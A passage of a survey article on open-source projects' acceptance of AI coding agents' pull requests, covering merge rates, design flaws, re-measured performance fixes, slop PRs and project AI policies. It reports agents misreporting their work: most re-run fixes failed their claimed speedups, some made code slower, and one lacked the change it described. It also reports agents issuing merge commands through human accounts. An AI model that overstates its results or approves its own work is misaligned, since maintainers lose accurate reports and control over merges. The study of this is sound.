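| No clear reason | 41.9% | 23.8% | 54.0% | 75.4% |

Newer versions had replaced 69.6% of the refused bot PRs, the same pattern that Alfadel and colleagues found for Dependabot's security updates. If that share applies to all the bot PRs that projects didn't merge, excluding the superseded ones raises the bots' merge rate from 51.8% to about 78%, almost the same as people's. The bots' 30-point deficit within repositories is therefore very weak evidence about trust.

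People opened many PRs that they never meant to merge, for instance to try something out. The estimate of 28.7% is rough (interval 14.5% to 42.9%) because the language model detected few of these PRs, so the correction is large. If it is roughly right, people's merge rate for changes they wanted to merge is higher than the measured rate, and agents trail by more than the study found.

Explicit rejections were rare in every group, and the hand-checked sample contained only 19, too few to compare the groups. The researchers also read 60 refused agent PRs, 30 undisclosed and 30 disclosed, from the types of change where agents did worst. Only four were closed for a reason that explicitly concerned agent-generated work, and all four were disclosed.

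If the same share (4 of 30, or 13%) held for all the disclosed PRs that projects didn't merge, stated objections to agents would account for about 3 of the 10.4 points by which disclosed agents trail people. The true figure could easily be half or twice that, and some of the PRs closed without a stated reason may have been closed because of the same objection.

### Similar rates of design flaws

Agents' PRs might be accepted less often because their configurations are worse. To check this, the researchers paired each agent's Terraform PR with the human PR from the same repository that was closest in time, at most 90 days apart. They searched both for six design flaws that can waste money or energy, such as oversized servers or logs that are never deleted.

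In the 2,645 pairs that concerned Amazon's cloud, 10.4% of the agents' PRs and 10.3% of people's introduced at least one flaw. Only the agent's PR did so in 179 pairs, and only the person's in 176. The odds ratio was 1.02, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.25, so a large difference is unlikely. By far the most common flaw was using a local file instead of shared storage for Terraform's record of what it has set up.

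The result is less clear for disclosed agents, which introduced flaws in 15.1% of their 351 pairs, compared with 13.1% for people. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.77 to 1.96, so these agents' odds of introducing a flaw could be nearly twice those of people. The search covered only these six flaws. It did not test whether the configurations worked or were secure, and maintainers may reject a change that fails in either respect. A quarter of the flaws the researchers confirmed by hand came with a stated justification, such as a legal duty to keep logs for a year.

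### Which changes the researchers would delegate

The study also sorts types of change by how far a project might delegate them to agents. It treats acceptance as comparable if the 95% interval for the within-repository difference rules out a deficit of more than 5 points for silent agents. A type with comparable acceptance needs "targeted review" if at least 15% of agents' PRs of that type widen access permissions or might destroy stored data, or if at least 5% introduce one of the six flaws. Otherwise, it goes into the "delegate" group. The researchers ask for "further evidence" on types where silent agents trail by 5 points or more and the interval excludes zero.

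| Type of change | Silent agents vs people | Disclosed agents vs people | Widens permissions | May destroy data | Adds a flaw | Group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Modify settings | −0.6 | −9.3 | 10.4% | 7.5% | 0.9% | Delegate |
| Fix | −1.2 | −6.1 | 11.9% | 4.2% | 0.5% | Delegate |
| Format | 0.0 | −6.9 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | Delegate |
| Create | −0.7 | −10.1 | 10.5% | 2.5% | 39.4% | Targeted review |
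| Extend | −0.4 | −10.4 | 24.1% | 5.6% | 6.7% | Targeted review |
| Migrate | +0.8 | −9.1 | 12.3% | 25.3% | 12.0% | Targeted review |
| Refactor | +0.1 | −11.2 | 2.0% | 15.2% | 14.9% | Targeted review |
| Remove | −2.3 | −7.8 | 1.7% | 27.9% | 3.3% | Targeted review |
| Upgrade | −11.6 | −12.2 | 1.1% | 3.4% | 0.0% | Further evidence |
| Document | −6.5 | −10.7 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | Further evidence |
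| Test | −9.6 | +2.7 | 0.3% | 0.6% | – | Further evidence |

Barrak and colleagues chose these thresholds after seeing the results, and they call the groups exploratory. If the threshold for permissions were 10% instead of 15%, modifications and fixes would both need targeted review, and only formatting could still be delegated. Even under the chosen thresholds, removals don't quite meet the standard for comparable acceptance. The figures on destroyed data are also tentative, because the sample used to check the language model contained only three such changes.

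Some PR types are in the "further evidence" group for reasons largely unrelated to the agents' work. Of ten refused upgrades by silent agents, automation closed four as inactive and newer updates replaced three. The language model also mislabelled 13 of 20 documentation PRs and 13 of 20 test PRs that the researchers read, often because the documentation or tests belonged to a new feature.

The risk thresholds reflect the task more than the agent. Creating infrastructure needs targeted review because it often adds a flaw, whether agents do it (39.4% of cases) or people do (39.8%). Across all PR types, undisclosed agents' PRs widened permissions more often than people's (14.2% compared with 9.8%), but the study could not establish that the difference was real.

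The groups also depend on PRs from undisclosed agents, which developers usually chose to submit under their own names, so they are weak support for letting an agent act without a person. Disclosed agents are closer to acting alone, and projects merged their PRs 6 to 12 percentage points less often than people's for every type except tests, where the estimate is too uncertain to use. About one in ten PRs that changed existing settings widened someone's access, even though this was the safest-looking substantial type. A project that wants to auto-merge such PRs could have software check each one for new permissions and send any that add them to a person, regardless of who wrote the PR.

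## Performance fixes measured again after the decision

An acceptance rate doesn't show whether the decisions behind it were right. For a refactoring or a new feature, this is hard to judge even afterwards because there is no single measure of success. A change meant to make software faster is easier to judge, since anyone can run the old and new versions and compare them. Qi and colleagues did this for a sample of agents' performance fixes, some merged and some not.

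The researchers started with 71,677 agent PRs, opened by late October 2025 in repositories with more than 100 stars. They narrowed these to 1,262 fixes in 582 repositories, using a text filter, then language models, and finally their own reading. Each fix was meant to remove an inefficiency from the running product, such as a repeated calculation or a memory leak.

Projects merged 625 of the 1,105 closed fixes (57%). The researchers count the other 480 as rejected, although Devin closed 37 of them itself for inactivity. Of the 480, 61% had no stated reason for rejection, and 37% were closed within a day without any written comment from a person. Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3%. Agents provided measurements for only 15% of the merged fixes and 20% of the rejected ones.

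### Running the rejected fixes

The researchers drew 30 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement. Seven would not run, because they needed a live database or a very large build. For the other 23, an AI agent that did not know the PR's outcome ran the same workload three times on the code before and after the change. If a PR claimed to make the code r_c times as fast, the claim held when the measured factor r_m satisfied

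r_m − 1 ≥ ½ (r_c − 1)

A fix claimed to double the speed passed if it made the code at least 1.5 times as fast. A fix with no claimed figure had to make it at least 1.2 times as fast.

Six of the 23 claims held, four held partly and 13 failed. Among the fixes whose claims failed, six made the software slower, five made no measurable difference, one crashed, and one did not contain the change it described. A fix to the query engine Opteryx made a query on 1,000 rows 80 times slower. A fix to Cal.com ran 25% slower and returned only half the time slots for one time zone.

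Some of the rejected fixes worked well. One cut a chart's redraws by a factor of 37. But a speed-up can come with a fault. A fix to browser-use, a tool that lets AI agents operate websites, was 1.19 times as fast but found only 1,334 of the 2,000 interactive elements on a test page.

Because only 23 fixes were measured, the share of claims that hold could be anywhere from about 13% to 46%. For 16 of the fixes, the AI agent had to invent the workload, which may not match the situation the fix was written for. Maintainers rarely gave a reason for their decisions or asked for figures, so the failures don't show that they had spotted the bad claims.

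### Running the merged fixes

The researchers chose 30 merged fixes that changed a test and could run without a network, a database or a user interface. They ran the old and new versions 12 times each at three workload sizes and judged each fix by its results at the largest size. They counted a fix as successful if the new version was clearly faster, by at least 5%, and reached any number claimed in the fix's description.

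Eighteen of the 30 fixes improved speed as claimed, three improved it by less than claimed, and nine produced no significant gain or made the code slower. Only ten of the fixes came with a numerical claim, and four of those reached the claimed figure.

Whether a performance fix helps can depend on the workload. In the Java library java-util, an agent replaced a linear search, which checks every key in turn, with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range left to check. The new search was 9% slower with the four keys in the PR's test and 4.8 times as fast with 600 keys. It also failed to find a key inserted in descending order, a bug the project later fixed.

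The researchers generated tests for every changed line and ran them on the code before and after each fix. The outputs differed for 24 of the 30 fixes. In ten, the difference was intended or harmless. The other 14 fixes changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention, on inputs their tests did not cover. One permission check, for example, began to refuse access that a role should have inherited.

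The tests that came with the fixes could rarely have shown whether the fixes worked. In 17 of the 28 cases where those tests ran on the old code, they passed there too. For example, a test that Copilot wrote for the build tool Rsbuild allowed 100 milliseconds for a job that the old code finished in about 0.04 milliseconds.

The researchers selected and measured the two samples differently, so comparing 18 out of 30 with 6 out of 23 does not show that maintainers pick the better fixes.

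| | Rejected fixes | Merged fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for | A reported measurement | A changed test and easy isolation |
| Fixes that ran | 23 | 30 |
| Fixes that claimed a number | 16 | 10 |
| Runs of each version | 3, on one workload | 12, at each of three sizes |
| Needed to pass, with a claimed number | Half the claimed gain | The full claimed gain |
| Needed to pass, without a number | 20% faster | 5% faster |

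The two samples were judged by different standards. A fix described as doubling the speed that made the code only 1.6 times as fast would pass in the rejected sample but fall short in the merged one. A fix with no stated speedup that made the code 10% faster could pass in the merged sample but would hold up only partly in the rejected one. Testing whether maintainers recognise good fixes would require drawing both samples at random and measuring them in the same way.

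### Who merged the fixes

Operators did most of the merging for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, while someone else merged the fixes from bot accounts.

| Agent | Account that opens the PR | Closed fixes | Acceptance rate | Merged fixes that the same account merged |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex | Operator | 408 | 73% | 81% |
| Claude Code | Operator | 51 | 73% | 84% |
| Cursor | Operator | 89 | 42% | 95% |
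| Jules | Bot | 15 | 73% | 0% |
| Copilot | Bot | 397 | 50% | 0% |
| Devin | Bot | 145 | 30% | 0% |

The zeros cover only merges where GitHub recorded who merged. Qi and colleagues conclude that the ranking largely follows the type of account. Cursor is a clear exception, because projects merged fewer than half of its fixes even though operators did nearly all of the merging. Jules is another exception, but it had only 15 fixes.

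Operators merged 306 fixes themselves, 209 of them within an hour. Of those 209, 97% have no written comment from a person. One was a Codex fix to wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio in web pages. It was supposed to store a sound's frequency data so that zooming would not recalculate it. The project's owner opened the 19-line PR and merged it four minutes later. The fix counts as a success in the acceptance rate, but the library still repeats the calculation for decoded audio because the code checks a new field that it never fills.

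That "someone else" may still be the operator, as apparently happened with Devin's fix to Cal.com. As *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* points out, the operator is reviewing someone else's work if the agent is the author, but their own work if the agent is a tool.

Agents' own accounts almost never give the final approval. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found that agent or bot accounts approved 54 merged PRs, 0.24% of the total, and that a person had reviewed 33 of those first. However, an agent can act through a human account. When Manji searched the session records at his startup, he found that agents had issued approval and merge commands. Somebody may have told them to, so neither the account name nor the command shows who made the decision.

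### Agents and people at the approval step

Qi and colleagues also compared 1,059 agent PRs, almost all by Devin, with 953 human PRs in the same five repositories. These PRs date from the first half of 2025 and cover all kinds of changes.

| | Agent PRs | Human PRs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Third-party review or comment | 89% | 95% |
| Third-party approval | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, of those approved | 95% | 96% |
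| Merged, of those not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged, of all PRs | 41% | 80% |
| Merged by someone other than the author | 39% | 35% |

Once a third party had approved them, PRs written by agents and by people were merged at almost the same rate. This is not very surprising, because reviewers usually approve a PR when they want it merged.

Most of the gap between 41% and 80% comes from PRs that no third party approved. If projects had merged 61% of the unapproved agent PRs, the agents' overall rate would have been about 73%. Of the unapproved human PRs that were merged, 88% were merged by their own authors, whereas Devin's PRs need someone else to merge them.

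Individual repositories strongly affect these figures. In crewAI, a framework for building AI agents, third parties approved 31 of 283 agent PRs and 205 of 284 human ones. Without crewAI, the approval rates would be about 44% for agents and 45% for people. In the data-transfer tool Airbyte, third parties approved agents' work far more often than people's (72 of 169 PRs, compared with 17 of 162), because people there mostly merged their own PRs without approval.

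The approval gap also appears outside crewAI. Among 358 closed performance fixes from a much wider set of repositories, third parties approved 24% of agents' fixes and 41% of people's. Projects merged 95% of the approved agent fixes and 94% of the approved human ones.

One case in crewAI comes close to an experiment. Devin proposed deleting two lines that, according to its PR description, put the same tool results into a model's prompt twice. A maintainer's account posted an automated AI review, nobody approved the PR, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved that PR within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. Two other performance fixes by agents in crewAI also stalled until a person submitted the same deletion. The developer may have checked the change and vouched for it,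 so prejudice against bots isn't necessarily why the outcomes differed.

The 89% in the table overstates how much attention people paid to the agents because it includes automated reviews like this one. In crewAI, such reviews were the only third-party comments on 162 of the 283 agent PRs.

### What predicts a merge

Acceptance of performance fixes rose with the agent's track record in the repository.

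| The agent's earlier PRs in the repository | Acceptance rate |
|---|---:|
| None | 37% |
| Some, but none merged | 31% |
| 1–4 merged | 51% |
| 5–19 merged | 58% |
| 20 or more merged | 70% |

The repository's record with other agent PRs made an even larger difference. Repositories that had merged at most 40% of those PRs accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%.

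The content of a fix mattered much less. Fixes that changed tests were accepted 55% of the time, compared with 58% for the rest, and the cause of the slowness made no clear difference. The researchers also built a statistical model of acceptance, adding features in steps and measuring the fit with pseudo R², which is 0 when a model fits no better than the overall average and rises as the fit improves. With the fix's size, tests, measurements and similar features, pseudo R² was 0.053. It rose to 0.119 when they added the agent and its writing style, then to 0.145 with the shape of the change and 0.232 with the repository's history with agents. This agrees with the finding by Tsay and colleagues that a submitter's ties to a project matter more than tests.

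Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones, which suggests that projects prefer fixes that replace code to fixes that add to it. The researchers also showed a language model 40 pairs of fixes without the outcomes. Each pair had one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. The model picked the merged fix in 33 pairs, often because it was easier to read. Maintainers may therefore respond to qualities that the researchers' categories did not capture, although the model could have seen some of these public PRs in training.

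Where operators merge their own agents' work, a repository's past merge rate partly reflects their habits as well as trust in agents. In repositories that had merged over 90% of their agent PRs, 97% of the merged Codex fixes had no third-party review. (These merge rates include later decisions.) A few busy projects also contribute many of the fixes. One Android app supplied 41 of the closed fixes, all by Codex, and merged 95% of them. Leaving out that app and the programming language Mochi lowers the overall acceptance rate only from 57% to 55%, but changes the rates for some types of project more.

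### What happens to merged code

Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, checked merged agent code without running it. They used SonarQube, a program that looks for likely faults and poor structure, to compare the code just before and just after the merge of each of 1,210 Python bug fixes from AIDev. About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one new issue. The rate ranged from 13% for Codex to 26% for Devin, except for Claude Code, where 8 of 15 fixes introduced one.

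Nearly nine in ten of the 1,190 new issues were code smells, such as repeated text or overly complex functions. Only 48 were probable bugs, but SonarQube gave 41 of those its highest severity rating. The most common was a function call with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a program. Cynthia and colleagues had no human fixes for comparison, so they can't say whether people would have done better. Comparisons between agents are also easily skewed, because one Cursor PR produced 233 of Cursor's 331 issues.

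Another approach is to measure how soon someone changes merged lines. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines in 215 repositories. When every PR counted equally, agent lines were changed at 0.83 times the rate of human lines in the same repositories (a hazard ratio of 0.83), so they tended to last longer. When every line counted equally, there was no clear difference, because a few huge PRs dominated the result.

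Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed 182 repositories for a year and found no clear overall difference either (a hazard ratio of 1.11, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 1.45). But bug fixes changed agent lines at a 49% higher rate than human lines, and after 180 days they had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. The relative burden of maintaining agent code was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of PRs that a project merged without review. That link only just reached statistical significance, and projects that skip review may differ in other ways too.

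The answer depends heavily on the method. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab analysed their data in 88 ways. For code by Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, 24 of 44 analyses found that it lasted longer than human code, 19 found no difference and one found that it changed sooner. Copilot accounted for most of the effect. For Devin, 40 of 44 found no difference, but only 31 repositories had both Devin's code and people's, so the comparison within repositories could have missed any difference smaller than threefold. The extra bug fixing that Xia and Miller found depended on how the researchers sorted commits. When Rahman and colleagues sorted the commits in their own data mainly by keywords, agent code needed less fixing than human code. When they used language models to sort them, it needed more. Neither difference was statistically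 significant.

Lines can also survive because nobody looks at them. The unused field in wavesurfer.js could stay for years without causing an error. Follow-up fixes are a more direct sign of trouble, and *Who Finishes the Job?* looks for later PRs that repair a specific earlier one. Within 30 days, 3.7% of merged agent PRs and 2.3% of merged human PRs needed such a repair. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agent PRs (interval 1.10 to 2.39). This is clearer evidence than the handful of reverts in dotnet/runtime.

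For 69.6% of the repairs to agents' PRs, the agent that opened the original PR also opened the repair. But in Rahman and colleagues' data, people made 87.7% of all later commits that changed agent code. These figures are compatible because most later changes don't repair a recent mistake.

### Trust without measurement

Relying on a track record makes sense when people notice failures. If an agent's bug fix breaks a program, somebody will probably complain, and the maintainer can be more careful next time. So a record of 20 merged PRs with no complaints is evidence that the agent's fixes work. The record can also show things that one PR can't, such as whether the operator understands what the maintainers want.

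People usually don't complain about a performance fix that does nothing. The maintainer merges it, the agent's acceptance record improves, and the next fix may get less scrutiny. If operators merge their own agents' work, the record may reflect only their own judgement. Most agent PRs in AIDev show no trace of human review. The record can also go out of date, because a company can replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name.

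Maintainers could correct for this by measuring a few fixes. Suppose an agent has 20 merged performance fixes and only 12 of them work, the same share as in the merged sample. That sample was not random, so the true share may be quite different. Without measurements, all 20 look like successes. If a maintainer re-runs five of them at random, there is about a 95% chance that she finds at least one that doesn't work. The simpler of the two procedures takes at most half an hour per fix, or two and a half hours for all five.

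## Open-source projects that limit AI contributions

People who opened a PR in a public project used to expect a maintainer to at least read it. During 2026, many open-source projects stopped promising that. Some limit how many PRs a stranger can have open, some ban AI-written code, and a few no longer accept outside code.

These projects limit AI contributions because a coding agent can produce a PR from one prompt, but somebody who knows the project still has to work out whether the change is correct and whether anyone needs it. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes et al., 2026) describes a tragedy of the commons, in which contributors benefit from code that takes little effort to produce, while reviewers have to check it. In these projects, unlike in dotnet/runtime, most of the extra work comes from strangers.

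According to Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, maintainers also used to take the effort of writing a patch as a sign that the patch might be good and that a newcomer might be worth teaching. Agents make effort a weaker sign of both, since they can write the description, the tests and the replies to reviewers as well as the patch.

Careful contributors may lose the most. Suppose a project receives 40 PRs a week, 30 of them worth merging, and its maintainers have time to review all 40. Then 80 careless PRs a week start arriving as well. If the maintainers can't tell which PRs are careless before reviewing them, they review only a third of the queue and merge about 10 of the good PRs instead of 30.

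### Apache DataFusion's growing queue

DataFusion is a query engine, the part of a database system that works out how to answer a request for data. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026), written by one of the project's maintainers, reports that it had about 300 open PRs in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first PR there each month more than tripled between June and October.

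On September 3, one account opened 12 PRs in under three hours. Several accounts sent PRs to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some had submitted over 500 PRs. Lamb believes most of the new PRs came from short prompts with little or no human checking, but he thinks most of the people behind them mean well.

The project now limits contributors without write access to three open PRs, not counting drafts. Under its AI policy, agents may open PRs only with meaningful human oversight. Maintainers use a script to find prolific authors, and they close PRs much sooner when review comments go unanswered or the answers are clearly unedited agent output. The project also moved its automated tests to contributors' own copies of the code, so the tests use the contributors' computing allowance.

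Only the last of these changes has had a clear effect so far. On some days in the autumn, tests waited more than seven hours to start, but CI now takes minutes again. The number of open PRs was still climbing on December 1, and Lamb doesn't expect that to change. It might have climbed faster without the limit, but a limit per person does little when the number of contributors keeps growing, because 167 accounts with three open PRs each would fill a queue of 500.

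Lamb has also changed whose work he reviews first. He used to favour newcomers, because the project needed more programmers and teaching them was an investment. But the flood of new PRs often kept long-standing contributors waiting weeks for his reviews. In October he announced new priorities in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026). He now favours people who use the software, earlier contributors, PRs that other contributors have approved, and accounts that are more than a year old and have a record elsewhere.

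Lamb writes that maintainers increasingly approve PRs, apparently because an agent did, so he tries to check approved PRs before anyone merges them. One PR shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 during review. If people pass on an agent's verdict as their own, a third-party approval is weaker evidence of human judgement than it used to be.

### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

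"AI slop" is a common name for low-value material that people generate with AI in large quantities. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* relies on maintainers to identify such PRs. The researchers searched 10,000 popular, mature projects for PRs with "slop", "AI spam" or similar terms in the title or a label. After removing 173 false matches, they had 1,786 PRs by 1,074 authors in 76 projects. The machine-learning library transformers and the Python library click accounted for 42% of the PRs. The number of PRs per month was very small until September 2025 and peaked at 342 in May 2026.

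Projects merged 11 of the 1,786 PRs (0.6%). This figure doesn't measure how often projects merge agents' PRs in general, because the researchers selected PRs that maintainers had already judged to be bad. Suppose a project receives 1,000 agent PRs, merges 700, closes 300 and labels 100 of the closed ones as slop. Its acceptance rate for agents is 70%, but a study of the labelled PRs would find a rate of zero. The study would find the same rate if the project had merged only 50 of the 1,000. The researchers compare their result with a merge rate of about 85% from before AI coding tools, but nobody had selected those older PRs for being bad.

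The sample is more useful for showing what maintainers object to. The median flagged PR had one commit and changed two files, the same as in the older data, so a size limit would let most flagged PRs through. Two thirds were linked to an issue. Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in 14% of them, and only after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%.

The researchers conclude that most of these PRs were closed without a stated reason, but their detailed count lists only 439 such cases, about a quarter of the total. The two largest projects account for 339 of them. In the other projects, maintainers gave no reason for closing roughly one PR in ten.

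When maintainers gave a reason, the most common were that the PR broke the project's AI policy (141 PRs), made no sense (122) or looked AI-generated (117). Fewer cited something easier to check, such as too little testing (67) or a failed build (42). Some of the PRs that "looked AI-generated" may have been beginners' own work. Only 4.1% of authors protested, but a newcomer whose PR was wrongly labelled may leave without objecting.

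### How much slop projects receive

Linux Foundation Research surveyed 234 open-source contributors and maintainers for a report that Red Hat sponsored. Respondents estimated that about 25% of incoming pull requests were slop, and 31% in larger projects, according to *Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026). The 25% figure is based on 111 people's estimates. The organisers recruited respondents through newsletters and social media, and maintainers with a slop problem may have been keener to answer.

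This estimate is hard to reconcile with a study that found the word "slop" in only 76 of 10,000 projects. But that count is a minimum, because the study missed any project that closes such PRs without using the word. The survey probably reflects the impressions of people affected by the problem.

Contributors described their own work more favourably. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that six in ten said they check AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it. Some may exaggerate, but a careless minority could also produce much of the slop, as the account with 12 PRs in three hours suggests.

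*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared activity in 294 popular projects in 2025 with predictions from a statistical model fitted to 2023 and 2024 data. The number of PRs was 6.8% higher than predicted, and the share merged was 1.1% lower. For people who contributed only once to a project, the merge rate was 18.2% lower than predicted, a fall of about nine percentage points from roughly 50%.

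The study covers all PRs from accounts not marked as bots, so it can't show that AI caused the change. Maintainers who had begun closing strangers' PRs unread would also have lowered the merge rate, even if the PRs were as good as before. One-time contributors accounted for only about 25 of the 520 extra PRs a week. But a stranger who sends a project a dozen PRs in one night counts as a recurring contributor, so many of the rest could also have come from strangers.

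### Bans, conditions and closed projects

Most projects with a written AI policy allow AI-generated code. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 policies, 245 from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and 36 from other well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code and 14.9% forbid it. But 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the change.

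The researchers found a policy at only about 12% of the 2,000 popular projects. In the Linux Foundation survey, 35% of the 119 people who answered the question said their project had a formal policy permitting AI use, and 10% said it banned AI contributions. Another 23% planned to write a policy, while 32% had none and planned none. With so few answers, the true share with a permissive policy could easily be anywhere from 27% to 44%, even if the respondents were typical.

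Projects ban AI contributions mostly for practical reasons. Robles and German studied the policies of 209 projects, 42 of which prohibited AI contributions. Thirty-four of the 42 cited the burden on maintainers, 33 cited code quality and 24 cited uncertainty about copyright. The programming language Zig bans AI partly because its maintainers see a first PR as a chance to train a future colleague, and an agent's work gives them little idea of who is worth training. Several other projects allow AI-written code but not AI-written bug reports. Tests can help check code, but someone has to try to reproduce a reported bug to find out whether it exists.

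Hora and colleagues also counted the measures that projects threaten or impose against slop in their policies. The most common, found in 91 policies, was closing PRs with little or no review. Another 39 threatened to ban or block users, and 26 ruled out fully autonomous agents. Vitest, a testing tool, labels PRs with no sign of human involvement "maybe automated" and closes them after three days unless a real person responds. In its policy, llama.cpp, a program for running language models, instructs agents that work without human oversight to stop and remove the project from their list of targets.

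GitHub has added controls that apply whether or not a contributor reads the policy. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) gives the dates of most of these controls, and GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) covers the August one.

| Date in 2026 | What maintainers can do |
|---|---|
| By mid-February | Turn PRs off, or accept them only from collaborators |
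| June 17 | Limit how many PRs a user without write access can have open |
| June 29 | Let only collaborators open issues |
| August 6 | Apply one PR limit to all of an organisation's repositories |
| October 28 | Exempt users automatically by account age or number of merged PRs |

According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, a PR that someone opens through Copilot or another agent counts toward that person's limit. Maintainers of AutoGPT and Homebrew praise the limits in the announcement, though GitHub is unlikely to quote unhappy users there. The limits apply to one repository or organisation at a time, so they can't stop someone from sending one PR to each of several hundred projects. GitHub says it is exploring ways to catch this.

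Some projects have gone further and closed themselves to most outside code, including code people write by hand. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) describes five such projects whose maintainers use agents heavily. The web browser Ladybird no longer accepts public PRs. OpenAI's Codex takes outside code only by invitation. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires a maintainer to vouch for first-time contributors. All five still welcome bug reports or discussion. Once a maintainer understands a problem, directing an agent to solve it can take less time than reviewing a stranger's solution.

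The maintainers of these projects delegate more of the writing to agents than before, but outsiders can no longer submit code, with or without an agent. The projects therefore haven't withdrawn trust from agents as such.

### When AI contributions become useful

The quality of AI submissions can improve within months. Until January 31, 2026, the project behind the network tool curl paid people who reported security flaws. According to Chiang's summary, lead developer Daniel Stenberg ended the payments to remove the incentive for invented reports, because the share of reports describing a real flaw had fallen from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% from 2025. Zorz reports that by April, Stenberg said the slop had stopped and curl was getting more and more good reports, almost all of them made with AI's help. Either the end of the payments or better models could explain the change,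 but the two came too close together to separate their effects.

Pull requests were never a problem for curl, because its maintainers don't spend time on one until it passes all 200 CI jobs. This approach filters pull requests by the work itself instead of by who submitted it. It was also the most popular approach in Afroz and colleagues' survey of 229 open-source practitioners, where 73% were likely to tighten their automatic checks and only 39% were likely to require a verified identity or an endorsement. But METR's reviewers rejected many patches that had passed automated tests.

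de Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, gives a more favourable account of AI patches. He maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, and estimates that about 80% of the PRs he receives involve AI. The early AI patches he saw, mostly in other people's copies of the code, covered up symptoms. Over the past year they have become roughly right. Users who would once have sent a bug report now send a possible fix, and he is grateful for it.

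He has two AI tools review each patch before he reads it line by line. If the author of an important fix disappears, he finishes the fix himself. He recently sent the game engine Godot a small bug fix that his team had tested in its own copy. He disclosed that he had used AI, and Godot rejected the fix under its rules. His team has 60 to 80 such improvements, and he says that teams like his keep them to themselves when a project's policy blocks them. He argues that such rules punish honesty, because a contributor who hides the use of AI can get the same code accepted.

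De Icaza's experience differs from Lamb's, probably because they are describing different senders. De Icaza assumes that every PR comes from a user who ran into a real problem. Lamb suspects that many of DataFusion's come from people who told an agent to find and fix bugs in open-source projects, and he too gives priority to actual users. De Icaza concedes that his kind of review would be hard to scale up in a project whose few core maintainers are already stretched.

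### What newcomers lose

Rules that favour known contributors make it harder for newcomers to become known. Lamb admits that his priorities create this chicken-and-egg problem, though he is confident that motivated newcomers will find a way. Robles and German are less sure of this. People tend to vouch for others like themselves, so a system like Ghostty's may narrow the pool of future maintainers. A small core team with good agents can also stay productive for years before anyone notices that it has no successors.

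*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors were 49% of all contributors but had made only 1.7% of the commits. A project that excluded them would lose almost none of its current output, which makes their loss easy to miss.

The reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* gave more weight to how newcomers take part in the current review than to their reputation alone. GitHub's automatic exemptions use account age and earlier merges, which are much easier to measure but don't show whether a contributor understands the change they are submitting.

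Filtering by sender doesn't make a project safe either. Chiang points out that in two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the malicious releases came from developer accounts that people already trusted. Limits on strangers don't prevent attacks through trusted accounts, though by reducing the number of PRs they may give maintainers more time to check everyone's work.

### How entry rules change acceptance rates

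Entry rules can change a project's acceptance rate substantially even if the agents and the maintainers' standards stay the same. For example, a hypothetical project receives 300 agent PRs in a year. Known contributors send 100, and maintainers merge 80 and close 20. Strangers send 200, and maintainers merge 40, close 40 and leave 120 unread. The project then closes the unread PRs, which makes its acceptance rate 40%. The next year it accepts PRs only from the known contributors, who send another 100 of the same quality, and the rate rises to 80%.

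| | Merged | Closed | Open | Acceptance rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before any rule | 120 | 60 | 120 | 67% |
| After closing the unread PRs | 120 | 180 | 0 | 40% |
| Next year, known contributors only | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |

The acceptance rate falls to 40%, then doubles because the project took away most people's right to submit. Someone who saw only the last two figures might think that the agents had improved or that maintainers had come to trust them.

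A limit on open PRs can raise or lower the acceptance rate. It may raise the rate if contributors submit only their best work. But GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) explains that someone who has reached the limit must close or merge a PR before opening another. If they close one to make room, it counts as unmerged even though no maintainer rejected it.

Disclosure rules affect which PRs researchers can identify as an agent's. Requests, a Python library, tells contributors to remove any line that names an AI as co-author, so agents' work there looks like people's. Other projects require such a line. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that Chen and colleagues found more disclosure in projects that had adopted an AI policy. A new policy can therefore move PRs from the human group to the agent group in a study, even if contributors work as they did before.

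Comparing agents' and people's acceptance rates within one repository can still mislead, because some projects restrict newcomers' use of AI. The type checker Mypy closes newcomers' PRs if a language model wrote most of the code, and the machine-learning library transformers doesn't allow AI in a first contribution. Until newcomers learn such a rule, the closures lower the agents' acceptance rate. After that, only established contributors submit agents' work, but newcomers still submit code they wrote themselves. Agents could then have a higher acceptance rate than people, even if the agents' code is no better.

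## Companies whose agents write most of the code

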